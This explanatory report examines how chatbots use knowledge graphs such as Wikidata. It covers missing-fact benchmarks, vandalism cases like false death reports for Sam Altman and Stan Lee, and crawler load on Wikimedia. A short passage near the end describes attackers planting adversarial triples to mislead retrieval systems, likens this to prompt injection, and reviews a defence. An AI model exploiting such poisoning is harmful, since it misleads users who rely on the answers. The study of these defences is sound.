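Women make up 28.7% of the people with a stated gender, including 11% of physicists and 50% of opera singers. These shares don't show how many women are missing, because historical discrimination kept many women out of the jobs and records that lead to an entry. *Filling in the Blanks?* cites research suggesting that Wikidata reflects the real world's gender imbalance, whereas Wikipedia exaggerates it. In either case, a chatbot will be wrong if it treats the list as a representative sample of humanity.

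Languages differ too, which matters because entity linking relies on an entry's labels and descriptions.

| Language | People with a label | People with a description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

Someone who asks in Hindi therefore cannot find some facts that are in the graph unless the software translates or transliterates the name first. The 100% figure for English is suspiciously high for a volunteer project, and may mean that the download included only people with an English label. If so, the true number of people is higher and the other percentages may be off.

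For a few properties, contributors are more likely to record some values than others. Only 15,240 people in Wikidata, or 0.2%, have a stated sexual orientation, and 75.5% of them are not heterosexual. In the surveys Kronk used for comparison, the share was about 12%. Contributors evidently tend to record this fact when it is unusual. If a chatbot used Wikidata to estimate what share of people are gay, its query would run without an error but return a very inaccurate number.

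*Filling in the Blanks?*, a review of 45 papers, offers an explanation for the unevenness. Most contributors work on a few subjects that interest them and rarely find out how others use the data. As Wikidata grows, it also becomes harder to keep track of what is missing.

### Deleting facts that others imply

Researchers can measure the effect of gaps by deleting triples from a graph and testing systems on questions that need them. But if they delete triples at random, some questions become impossible to answer, and a low score may reflect the missing facts rather than a weakness in the system. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRINK, a benchmark designed to avoid this problem by deleting only triples that a system could still work out from the rest of the graph.

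A program called AMIE3 first searches the graph for rules, such as "if X has a parent Z, and Z has a child Y, then X and Y are siblings". It rates each rule by its confidence:

confidence = cases where the conditions and the conclusion are both in the graph / cases where the conditions are in the graph

The researchers kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. For each rule, they chose up to 30 cases in which every triple was present, then deleted the conclusion and kept the conditions. They deleted no triple that another case needed as a condition. GPT-4 then wrote a question about each deleted triple.

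One question from Wikidata asks which series the Lumia 610 phone belongs to. The graph no longer contains the answer, Nokia Rise, but it still records that the Lumia 620 followed the 610 and belongs to that series.

They did this with three graphs. Family is a small synthetic graph of relatives, FB15k-237 is an extract from Freebase, and Wikidata5m is an extract from Wikidata with 20.5 million triples. They deleted about 10%, 3% and 0.2% of the triples, respectively. The benchmark has 42,265 questions in all.

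In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested six systems. RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever were trained on each graph's questions, while Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT used GPT-3.5 Turbo without this training. The table shows their F1 scores on the Wikidata questions.

| System | Trained on the questions | Complete graph | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGPT | No | 0.81 | 0.40 |
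| Plan-on-Graph | No | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | No | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| RoG and GNN-RAG | Yes | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| G-Retriever | Yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The untrained systems' scores fell by half. RoG and GNN-RAG lost much less, probably because they had trained on questions with the same kinds of gap. G-Retriever's score hardly changed, but it was already low.

Overall scores can barely change when a triple is deleted, because many questions have several right answers and only one of them lost its triple. Zhou and colleagues also tested Generate-on-Graph, a 2024 system that asks the language model to supply missing triples. On the Family graph, 60% of its replies contained at least one right answer before the deletions and 58% did afterwards. But the share of those replies that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%. A user who asked for somebody's brothers could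 have received a plausible list with one brother missing.

About 70% of the failures occurred because the software never retrieved the alternative path. In the rest, the model had the path and still answered wrongly. For example, one system retrieved a triple that links the actor Ian Holm to his spouse, Penelope Wilton, but answered the question "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?" with "Marriage". The tests used models from 2023, and a current model would be unlikely to make that mistake, but better models would not necessarily fix the more common retrieval failures.

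Some of the benchmark's rules are also weak. When a rule with a confidence of 0.3 applies, the graph contains its conclusion in only three of every ten cases, although some of the other seven conclusions may be true but missing. One question asks for the currency of the film *Annie Hall*'s budget, and the path to the answer runs from the film's country to New York to the currency of New York's economic statistics. A cautious system might reasonably decline to answer from that path. When given both the path and the rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o found 84% to 94% of the deleted answers, so the questions are answerable, but a real system gets far less help.

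### Names and loose scoring

In most of its tests, BRINK replaces each entry's name with a random number, so a model can't answer from memory. Barack Obama, for example, might become 39. When the researchers restored the names, scores rose substantially. Official Freebase identifiers helped little more than random numbers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on what the model has memorised. That is probably part of the explanation, but names also show what kind of thing they refer to. A model can recognise "United States Dollar" as a currency without knowing anything about the film's budget, but it can't do that with the number 1109. The test doesn't separate this effect from memorisation.

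The researchers also found that earlier papers had scored their systems more generously than they stated. RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever describe their main measure as Hits@1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is right. Their code doesn't rank the answers, and for RoG and GNN-RAG it accepts any reply that contains the right answer. It would accept "not Barack Obama" when the answer is Barack Obama. Other papers reused the published figures as though they were comparable. Accuracy also fell under the loose scoring after the deletions, from 70% to 63% for RoG and from 58% to 45% for Plan-on-Graph.

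### Which gaps do the most harm

BRINK always deletes the triple that directly answers the question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compared gaps in different places. They used 1,050 of the questions that Zhang and colleagues had generated from Wikidata, each with a small graph of supporting triples, and removed about 30% of those triples in four ways:

- at random
- around the entries that the question names, sparing triples that touch the answer
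- by property, starting with the most common one
- at the answer or one hop away from it

For the Monaco question, the triple giving the race's location belongs to the second group and the triple naming its winner belongs to the fourth. The table shows the average loss in F1 points for each type of system, calculated from the paper's results for 13 systems. A minus sign means the scores improved.

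| Type of system | Random | Near the question's entries | By property | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neural networks (3) | 3.1 | −11.7 | −1.7 | 12.1 |
| Graph prompting methods (3) | 8.9 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Agents (3) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Language models given the triples directly (4) | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 16.9 |

Gaps near the answer did the most harm to all 13 systems, with losses of 10.3 to 21.3 points. They also did the most harm when 10% or 50% of the triples were removed, which was tested on two of the four language models that read triples directly. The same was true for all four models when the scoring accepted answers with the same meaning but different wording.

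Removing triples near the question's entries sometimes helped, especially for one neural network, which gained 24 points, apparently because those triples had interfered with its answers. Language models that read the triples directly changed by only a few points, in line with Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples do them little harm. The small loss may not carry over to a live system, because this test supplied the supporting triples. In the full Wikidata, a search that starts at the circuit would never reach the race if the "location" triple linking them were missing.

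When triples near the answer were missing, models that received triples directly lost 14.4 points on questions with one answer and 30.2 points on questions with several. The larger loss was more than half of the 54.5 points they scored on those questions with every triple present. Scores also fell more when the supporting graph was small (26.7 points) than when it was large (7.4 points), probably because small graphs offered fewer other routes to the answer.

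Unlike BRINK, MissDiag doesn't check that the answer can still be inferred after the removal, so some of the loss comes from questions that no system could have answered from the remaining triples.

### Inferring the missing link

One remedy is to infer the missing fact from the rest of the graph, as El Khatib and Difallah's system XoG does. When an entry has a gap, XoG looks up which properties entries of the same type usually have. Most Grand Prix entries have a "winner", so XoG can consider that property even for a Grand Prix entry that lacks one. A second component, trained on the graph's existing triples, scores other entries as possible values for the missing property. A language model then chooses among the candidates.

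The figures are the percentages of WebQSP questions answered correctly in a test that removed 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers.

| Language model | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete graph | Think-on-Graph, 40% removed | XoG, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

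With two strong models from 2026, an ordinary agent using the damaged graph did slightly worse than the same model with no graph. XoG recovered most of the loss. The exact sizes of these gains are doubtful because WebQSP's answer key has errors and scoring varies. For example, Agrawal and colleagues reported a score about 15 points lower for GPT-3.5 alone on the same benchmark.

XoG's designers say it recovers links from the graph's structure, not the language model's memory. But the model chooses among candidates with readable names, so it can use its memory at that step. In the Monaco example, the scoring component would probably propose several drivers who raced that season, including Senna, Mansell and Prost. If the model picked Prost, it would most likely be because it remembered the race.

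Inference is safer for facts that follow from others, such as who somebody's siblings are or which series a phone belongs to, than for facts like who won a race, which nothing else in the entry determines. A chatbot that infers a link should therefore label it as an inference and show the triples it used, so that the reader can judge whether the inference is sound.

Another method adds temporary links during a search. INSES, the system in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, can jump from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" because the two have similar embeddings, even if no triple connects them. It doesn't save these jumps in the graph, because a permanent link between "butterflies" and "female butterflies", for instance, might later lead software to infer that all butterflies lay eggs. The paper tests INSES on graphs that software extracted from documents, where the same thing often appears under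 several names. Wikidata's shared identifiers make such missing links less common.

### Letting the model fill the gap

Generate-on-Graph takes the simplest approach, letting the language model write the missing triple from memory. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, compared it with their own system, TGComplete, which adds a triple only if it finds support in Wikipedia. Both systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and were tested on 300 questions from each benchmark, using graphs with 40% of the needed triples removed.

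| Benchmark | System | Triples added | Matched a deleted triple | Supported by a passage | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | Generate-on-Graph | 507 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 16.8% | 38.3% |
| WebQSP | Generate-on-Graph | 370 | 13.5% | 3.5% | 64.0% |
| WebQSP | TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 11.7% | 68.3% |

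Generate-on-Graph answered far more questions correctly than Think-on-Graph, which got 10.7% and 20.7% right, even though very few of the triples the model wrote from memory matched those the researchers had deleted. The added triples explain little of this lead. Kang and colleagues traced each correct answer and found that 95% to 97% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers didn't depend on any unsupported triple. Most could be reached through true triples the system already had.

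Other correct answers came from the model's memory after its search of the graph failed. These made up 31% of the correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions and 15% on WebQSP. The same thing happens in the Monaco example, where the chatbot recalls Prost but credits the graph. The benchmark counts these answers as successes for the graph system, but a user who tries to trace one will find nothing.

### Falling back on text

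TGComplete's procedure starts when the search reaches a gap. It looks for relevant passages in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles, extracts a candidate value and calculates a score:

score = 0.35 × agreement between articles + 0.65 × the model's verdict on whether the passages support the triple

Both parts range from 0 to 1. The system adds the triple if the score is at least 0.5 and the triple doesn't contradict one already in the graph, for example by giving a second date of birth. Otherwise it searches up to twice more with a narrower query, and leaves the gap open if those searches also fail.

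The table shows that this check makes the added triples more reliable, but still not very reliable. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that the passages supported only 12% to 17% of the triples TGComplete accepted. The small model that ran the system had accepted too many of its own proposals.

The check also rejected many correct triples, which made up 24% to 50% of its rejections. To find out why, Kang and colleagues searched the full text of every article for passages supporting the correct triples that the systems had proposed. They found none for 76% to 96% of these triples, depending on the system and the test. They call this a provenance gap. Freebase holds many facts that articles spread over several sentences, mention only in passing or never mention. A passage can also contain both names without stating the fact. For the claim that people speak English in Cyprus, the only match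 came from the phrase "James II of Cyprus".

A missing passage is therefore weak evidence that a triple is false. But the size of the gap depends on how narrow the search was. The search covered only one collection of articles, left out their tables and fact boxes, and required a single passage to contain the whole fact. Wikipedia often gives race results in tables, and Autosport's report confirms Prost's win in ordinary prose. A live web search would probably close part of the gap, though the paper didn't test one.

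Retrieving text does not always help either. The small model answered 40% of the WebQSP questions and 13% of the ComplexWebQuestions ones on its own, but only 34% and 8% with ordinary text retrieval from the same articles. On 200 further questions that required recent facts, Generate-on-Graph scored 13.5% and TGComplete 14.5%, so neither method helped much when the graph was out of date.

For a chatbot with a stronger model and web access, text is still the most promising fallback, because the reply can cite a page the reader can open. The order in which the chatbot searches the graph and text matters less than how it decides to switch from one to the other. INSES, for instance, switches from text to its graph when its confidence in the text answer is low. With a curated graph, it would make sense to search the graph first and then the web if the entry lacks the property.

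### Declining to answer

If neither the graph nor the web supplies the fact, a chatbot can say so. Whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model has a probability q of being right, guessing is better than refusing only when

q > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, guessing is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. Canedo's models scored about 0.3 without any triples, so their average guess would fall below both thresholds.

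Most benchmarks, including BRINK and MissDiag, score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, which amounts to setting c at zero. Guessing can then raise a system's score but never lower it, so developers who tune systems to these benchmarks will tend to produce ones that guess. A benchmark on incomplete graphs should include questions that have become unanswerable and reward systems for recognising them.

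A good refusal is also specific. From "Wikidata has an entry for this race but lists no winner", the user learns that the software found the right entry and where somebody could add the fact. For a list, the chatbot can say "Wikidata lists nine" without claiming that there are only nine. It can make that claim if it has a reason to think the list is complete, such as a stored total that matches the number of links. Researchers have built a prototype that lets people declare an entry complete for a given property, but it collected only about 10,000 declarations, which is few for a graph with over 100 million entries.

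## What happens when the graph is wrong?

If the Wikidata entry for the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix wrongly listed Ayrton Senna as the winner, a query would run without an error and return a real driver who raced that season. A missing triple can sometimes be noticed because the query returns an empty result, but a false triple has the same form as a true one, and a model restricted to answering from the graph will usually repeat it. Someone has to catch the error before then, and how hard that is depends on how the error got into the graph.

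### How errors get into a graph

Many false statements were true when somebody entered them. A company moves its headquarters or a president leaves office, and nobody updates the entry or adds an end date. Freebase is the extreme case, because nobody can update it any more.

Software can also merge two people who share a name. In *Why does Google think I'm dead?* (2024), the journalist Tom Faber describes finding his photo in a knowledge panel about a Cambridge physicist of the same name who died in 2004. The Next Web reported in *A Google algorithm misidentified a software engineer as a serial killer* (2021) that Google had put a photo of the engineer, Hristo Georgiev, next to the killer's details. In such cases, the photo and the biography can both be genuine, and only the link between them false.

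Extraction software sometimes misreads a correct text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: You're Really Dead, Really* reports that Google's graph once listed the writer Amy Wilentz as dead because her Wikipedia page mentioned her father's death. *Google's Knowledge Panels Are Magnifying Disinformation* (Kelly, 2019) gives a looser example, in which a search for "self-hating Jew" produced a panel with a photo of the comedian Sarah Silverman. Google attributed this to a news article that contained both the phrase and the picture.

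Vandals enter false facts, often as a joke. In December 2023 a prankster changed Eminem's Wikipedia article to say that he had died, and Newsweek reported that Google's panel automatically displayed the false claim.

People who want to promote a cause, a company or themselves are harder to catch than pranksters, because they want the claim to look ordinary and to last. In August 2019, Kelly found a panel, credited to Wikipedia, that called the far-right "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville "an equal rights movement". That wording was crude enough to notice, but a company that inflated its number of employees would attract less attention.

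Finally, a contributor or a bot can accurately copy a claim from a source that is wrong. Poynter (2018) mentions a fabricated Wikipedia article that survived for a decade before editors deleted it in 2015. Any graph that drew on Wikipedia during those years could have copied false claims from the article, and a program comparing the graph with its source would have found no discrepancy.

The same error can have different causes in different databases. If a vandal adds a false claim to Wikipedia and Google's software copies it, the error is deliberate in Wikipedia, but in Google's database it comes from a normally good source. Language models that write entries can also introduce errors by misreading a source or inventing one.

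### How common errors are

There doesn't seem to be a measured error rate for Wikidata as a whole. If 5% of its statements are false, checking 1,000 random ones would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but somebody would have to find out whether each one is true. Many of them would also be about scientific papers, so the average would be a poor guide to the error rate for the people, companies and places that users ask about.

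Rates for individual properties are more useful, and they vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that few of Wikidata's founding years conflicted with the web, but three-quarters of its company headquarters did, since a headquarters can move at any time. Not every conflict is an error in Wikidata, because web pages also go out of date.

YAGO's makers had people compare samples of its facts with Wikipedia and estimated that about 95% were correct. This measures how accurately the software extracted facts from Wikipedia, so a false claim in Wikipedia counts as correct if the software copied it accurately.

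Vandalism is easier to count because editors undo it. In 2018 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, estimated that about 2.5% of daily Wikipedia edits were vandalism, according to Poynter. At Poynter's figure of ten edits a second, that is more than 21,000 a day. Google told Poynter that less than 0.1% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in its knowledge panels are vandalism. The two percentages cover different sets of edits, but they suggest that editors and Google's filters together remove most vandalism.

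Google's figure still allows for up to one bad edit in a thousand. If its panels took in 100,000 edits a day, up to 100 could be vandalism. The figure also doesn't account for how many people see each edit, and a false death date for a celebrity reaches far more people than a wrong founding year for a village club.

### Sam Altman, August 2026

The best-documented recent case began on 12 August 2026, when somebody rewrote the opening of Sam Altman's Wikipedia biography at 09:47 UTC to claim that the OpenAI chief executive had been assassinated in Seattle that day. Another volunteer reverted the edit 42 minutes later, at 10:29. These times come from the Wikipedia revision history, as reported in tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*.

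At 12:36, more than two hours after the revert, a user posted a screenshot of Google's knowledge panel showing the false date of death, and it spread quickly. The panel still described Altman as the current chief executive. Three minutes later, a second account added the death date to Wikipedia again, and editors removed it within minutes. The article received 22 edits that day, compared with five in the previous 12 days. In *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) report that several temporary accounts briefly put the claim back, after which Wikipedia semi-protected the page, limiting editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

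Google acknowledged the error several hours after users noticed it and said that nobody at the company had made the change by hand. The date was gone by 20:19 UTC, according to Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026). If the user took the screenshot shortly before posting it, the panel kept the error for two to ten hours after Wikipedia corrected it.

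tbreak, citing a reconstruction by Search Engine Watch, attributes the wrong date to the Knowledge Graph. The timing might suggest that Google's AI-written answers were to blame, but the answer could be wrong without a language model making anything up.

### The California Republican Party, May 2018

Shortly before California's 2018 primary election, Google's panel for the state's Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Vice News noticed this on 31 May and asked Google about it, and Google removed the list of ideologies the same day (Fortune, 2018).

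Accounts of the original edit differ. CBS News' *Wikipedia Blamed For Google Linking California GOP To Nazism* (2018), which carries an Associated Press report, says that an anonymous user added the word on 24 May and that another editor reversed the change a week later. A second attempt, on the afternoon of 31 May, lasted a minute. Poynter describes an edit made around 07:40 UTC on 31 May that lasted less than a minute, and suggests that Google's software happened to copy the page during that time.

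The Associated Press version seems more likely because it doesn't need such a coincidence, and the word could have gone unnoticed for a week. Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018) reproduces a statement in which Wikimedia said that the vandalism was not visible in the text of the article. People reading Wikipedia would have had no reason to correct it, while Google's software read the underlying data and displayed it to everyone.

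### Stan Lee, July 2018

The third case started in Wikidata itself. In early July 2018 a user added a date of death to the entry for the comics writer Stan Lee, who was 95 and alive. CinemaBlend's *Siri Is Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018) describes how a reporter's son asked Siri for Lee's age, and Siri replied that Lee had died on 2 July. The reporter searched the news and found no report of his death.

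Siri was still saying that Stan Lee was dead the next morning, according to ComicBook.com's *Siri Was Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018). Lee did not die until that November. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the claim to the Wikidata edit and reported that the entry had been restored, apparently in less than a day. Neither report gives the exact time of the edit or the correction.

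It was one of several such errors. Vice notes that Siri had wrongly declared John Travolta dead in 2017 and later did the same to Bob Dylan.

### Why one false triple can do so much harm

A false statement in Wikipedia's data or in Wikidata can reach the users of every product that copies it, including people who never visit either site. Claire Wardle, who then directed the anti-disinformation organisation First Draft, says in Poynter's article that this reach gives people who spread falsehoods a disproportionate "return on investment".

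Facts shown outside Wikipedia also lose context that could help readers spot an error. A Wikipedia reader can see that a claim has no citation or that a paragraph reads oddly. Magnus Pharao Hansen, an anthropologist and longtime Wikipedia editor, told Poynter that people are sceptical on Wikipedia but not alert to such signs when the same information appears on another platform. Siri's users heard one short sentence in its usual voice. When a chatbot reads Wikidata through a tool that omits references, its users can't see whether a claim has a source either.

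One triple can also spoil the answers to many questions. The reporter's son had asked about Lee's age, not whether he was alive. The same error would have left Lee out of a list of living comics writers and included him in a count of people who died in 2018. Web pages are harder to combine, so a false sentence on one of them mostly stays there.

A web search usually offers some protection because other pages contradict the false one. But this protection exists mainly for famous subjects, and a chatbot that relies on a single vandalised page is no better protected than one that relies on a single triple.

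### How corrections spread

Shared data should also make corrections efficient. When an editor removes a false date from Wikidata, every product that reads Wikidata can stop repeating it, and nobody has to contact dozens of publishers. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that an error stays in the source for *d* minutes, and a product copies the source every *T* minutes. If *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a copy catches the error is *d*/*T*. The product then displays it until the next copy, *T* minutes later. The average time for which the product displays the error is therefore

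(d / T) × T = d

If an error stays in the source for 42 minutes, as the first Altman edit did, a product that copies the source once a day has about a 3% chance of picking it up, and would then keep it for 24 hours. A product that copies every hour has a 70% chance of picking it up, and would keep it for an hour. In both cases the error lasts an average of 42 minutes in the product, counting the times it is never copied. Copying more often therefore doesn't reduce the average harm, but correcting the source sooner reduces it for every product.

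The documented cases fit this only partly.

| Case | Time at the source | Time in the product | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 42 minutes at first, then brief repeats | Probably two to ten hours after the first revert | Google removed the date the same day |
| California Republican Party | About a week, on the likelier account | Until 31 May | Google intervened after Vice News asked |
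| Stan Lee | Apparently less than a day | Apparently less than a day | Somebody restored the Wikidata entry |
| Ehud Reiter's nationality | Unknown | A few years | A Google employee helped |

The Stan Lee error best supports the argument, since one edit caused it and another ended it. When vandals repeatedly replaced Wikipedia's image of Donald Trump with an obscene one, Siri's answer kept switching back and forth with the edit war, according to a Wikipedia administrator quoted in iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*. Corrections reached Siri almost immediately, but so did each new act of vandalism, and Apple replaced the Wikipedia result with web results.

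In the California case, Google said its systems would have fixed the panel once they had processed the removal from Wikipedia, but that it had sped up the process. We can't tell how long the panel would otherwise have stayed wrong. Altman and the California party also had journalists and millions of other people interested in them, unlike Reiter, a computer scientist whom a panel wrongly called Israeli (Reiter, 2019). He sent feedback, and nothing happened. He later verified his identity with Google and asked again, without success. Less than a week after he published a blog post about the error, the panel described him as American, thanks to Danny Sullivan, who works for Google.

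Correcting a shared source fixes an error only if the error is in that source. If Google's software attaches the wrong photo to a correct entry, as happened to Faber, editing Wikipedia does not help. Only Google can change its graph, so the person affected depends on Google's feedback system.

An answer written by a language model can be even harder to correct than a graph, where somebody can delete the false triple. PPC Land reports that Google's AI told users the humour columnist Dave Barry had died, confusing him with a political activist of the same name. After Barry sent feedback, the system removed accurate details of his career but still said he was dead. It then replaced his achievements with facts about the activist.

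Corrections also don't reach the people who have already seen the error. A user who heard from Siri that Stan Lee was dead wasn't told when the entry changed. And the publicity that leads to a correction can prompt imitators, as the new edits to Altman's article suggest.

### What the safeguards catch

Ranks and dates help most with outdated statements, because a query can skip a value that editors have replaced and a chatbot can give a date with its answer. But neither helps until somebody notices the change. A deprecated rank also records that editors examined a value and rejected it, which makes a bot less likely to import the same mistake again.

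Wikidata also lets contributors attach constraints to a property. For example, a person should have one date of birth, and a place of birth should be a place. Software lists the entries that break these rules, but usually warns editors instead of blocking the change. This works well for finding entries that mix up two people, since an entry with two birth dates sixty years apart probably describes two people. It works poorly for plausible false claims such as Stan Lee's false date of death, which was in the right format, came after his birth and gave him a believable age.

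Checking several facts against each other would be a stronger test. Google's panel for Altman gave a date of death and a current job, which can't both be right. The software could have held back the date of death until it found support elsewhere. This rule would also delay reports of many real deaths, because editors often add the date before they mark the person's jobs as ended, but a short delay does little harm.

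Comparing the graph with text would have caught the Stan Lee error in seconds, as the reporter's news search did. A very famous person's death produces so many reports that their absence is strong evidence against it, but a lack of reports is almost no evidence that an obscure person is alive. Kang and colleagues found that a large share of true triples had no supporting passage in the articles they searched. Comparison also fails when the text and the graph share a source. For example, a program that checked Google's panel against Wikipedia at 10:00 UTC on 12 August 2026 would have found that they agreed.

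Patrolling, in which volunteers and programs review recent edits, removes most crude vandalism quickly. Wikimedia says that editors address most vandalism on Wikipedia within ten minutes, and it uses an algorithm to flag suspicious edits. Patrolling works less well on entries that few people watch. J. Nathan Matias, a researcher then at Princeton, told Poynter that he expected Wikipedia to resist manipulation of breaking news fairly well, but that the risks were greater "on the fringes of knowledge and attention". Language models have also learned the least about these subjects, so their training gives them the least protection against a false triple.

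The companies that copy the data can add their own filters. Google's Danny Sullivan said in March 2020, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that Google did "a variety of things" to watch for Wikipedia vandalism, but he gave no details. Google also licenses some data that the public can't edit, including sports scores, share prices and weather forecasts.

A waiting period would be a simple additional filter. If Google had ignored any new date of death until it had stayed on Wikipedia for an hour, the first Altman edit would not have reached its panel, though genuine deaths would have appeared an hour late. The same rule would not have stopped the hidden "Nazism" edit if that edit really lasted a week, because a delay helps only when editors remove the error before the delay ends.

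### Planted and injected errors

Unlike most vandals, an attacker who wants to influence a chatbot would prefer that nobody notice the false triple. In a separate study that Canedo cites, Zhao and colleagues planted adversarial triples in a graph and reduced the F1 of RoG, one of the trained retrieval systems, from 70% to 38%. Canedo compares the danger to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A planted triple contains no instruction for a filter to find, so controlling who may edit the graph matters more than inspecting the prompt.

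There is less evidence about how well defences work. The closest is *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system called CS-RAG on graphs with deliberately injected errors. Its relevance to Wikidata is limited because language models extracted the graphs from documents and the errors are random, whereas an attacker would choose them.

Ma and colleagues first checked by hand for extraction errors. A model may weaken a relation, so that "nominated for" becomes "associated with", or link two things merely because they are in the same sentence. It may even reverse the meaning, as when a report that did not find a link between a drug and strokes became a triple linking the two. Models also leave out triples that connect two facts, or drop a date.

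CS-RAG starts by having a language model break the question into small steps, with several wordings of each relation. For the Monaco question, one step would look for a race at Circuit de Monaco and another for that race's winner. The software finds triples that might fit a step, and a second model scores them. The scores become probabilities that add up to 1, from which the software calculates an effective number of candidates:

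N = 1 / Σ p²

If one candidate is the clear favourite, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, N is about 1.2. If three candidates are equally likely, N is 3. When N is below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.0, depending on the question set, the system follows the graph to the next step. Otherwise it searches the documents for that step and doesn't use the doubtful candidates as a starting point.

The researchers then corrupted between 10% and 50% of the triples, either throughout the graph or only within two hops of the things named in the question. They swapped entities, reversed relations, and removed triples and dates. For example, Marie Curie's birthplace became Paris, and Mary Shelley became the child of her own son. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly constant on all three sets of multi-hop questions, while the scores of the four systems they compared it with fell. Those scores fell faster when the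 errors were close to the things named in the question, which is where an attacker would put them.

Ma and colleagues also compared graphs that better and worse language models extracted from the same documents. They used F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers.

| System | Graph from Qwen-3-1.7B, a very small model | Graph from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
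|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 4.8 | 28.2 |
| HippoRAG2 | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 | 70.4 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 70.6 |

With the better graph, CS-RAG only matched GFM-RAG. On another question set, 2WikiMultihopQA, GFM-RAG scored higher with the good graph from GPT-4o mini (76.9 against 71.0). CS-RAG's advantage is that a bad graph lowers its HotpotQA score by only about four points.

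Much of this resilience comes from using the graph less. On HotpotQA, CS-RAG relied on the graph from the very small model for only 16% of the steps, compared with 60% for the Gemini graph, and searched the text for the rest. Lowering the threshold so that it searched the text more often raised its F1 on HotpotQA from 69.8 to 72.1, although each search took longer. Even when following the graph, CS-RAG uses it as an index to the documents and gives the answering model the passages the triples came from, which the injected errors did not change.

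Wikidata has no such set of intact documents behind it. A chatbot could instead open the reference for each statement it uses and answer from that page, but many statements have no reference. Calculating N wouldn't help either, because it measures whether one candidate stands out, not whether that candidate is true. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a step with a single wrong candidate can pass the check. Stan Lee's entry had only one date of death, so N would have been exactly 1.

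## How does use by AI affect the graphs themselves?

Siri wrongly told people that Stan Lee was dead until someone corrected Wikidata. Answers grounded in a knowledge graph stay reliable only as long as people keep correcting it. AI companies now put a heavy load on Wikidata's servers, and language models have started to add facts to knowledge graphs as well as read them.

### Who does the upkeep

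According to Wikimedia Deutschland's brochure *The Challenge of Generative AI*, over 12,000 volunteers verify, update and expand Wikidata. Wikidata has about 119 million entries, or roughly 10,000 per volunteer, so most entries probably have nobody watching them.

Volunteers therefore rely on bots, which need the community's permission. In March 2026, for example, somebody asked to run a bot that removes references to deleted Wikipedia articles, according to a Wikidata newsletter copied on Wikipedia's *User talk:Legoktm*. A simple program can do this because the rule is clear. Checking whether a company has moved its headquarters is much harder to automate because it requires finding and reading a good source.

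There seem to be no public figures for how many people maintain the commercial graphs. The cases in the previous section suggest that Google's software does most of the copying and that staff step in when somebody complains. Google's graph also depends partly on volunteers, since it takes facts from Wikipedia.

### Traffic from machines

Programs sent most of the queries to Wikidata even before chatbots became popular. According to *Wikidata SPARQL analysis* (2018), a few bots dominated the traffic to Wikidata's public query service in mid-2017, when it handled about 3.8 million requests a day and fewer than 0.05% of queries timed out.

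Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, have increased the load on all of Wikimedia's sites. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that the foundation's bandwidth use has grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Wikimedia can serve most human readers cheaply because it keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world. Bots also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and these requests go to the main data centres, where serving them costs more.

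These figures cover every Wikimedia project, so they don't show how much of Wikidata's load comes from AI. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes particularly strong demand for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

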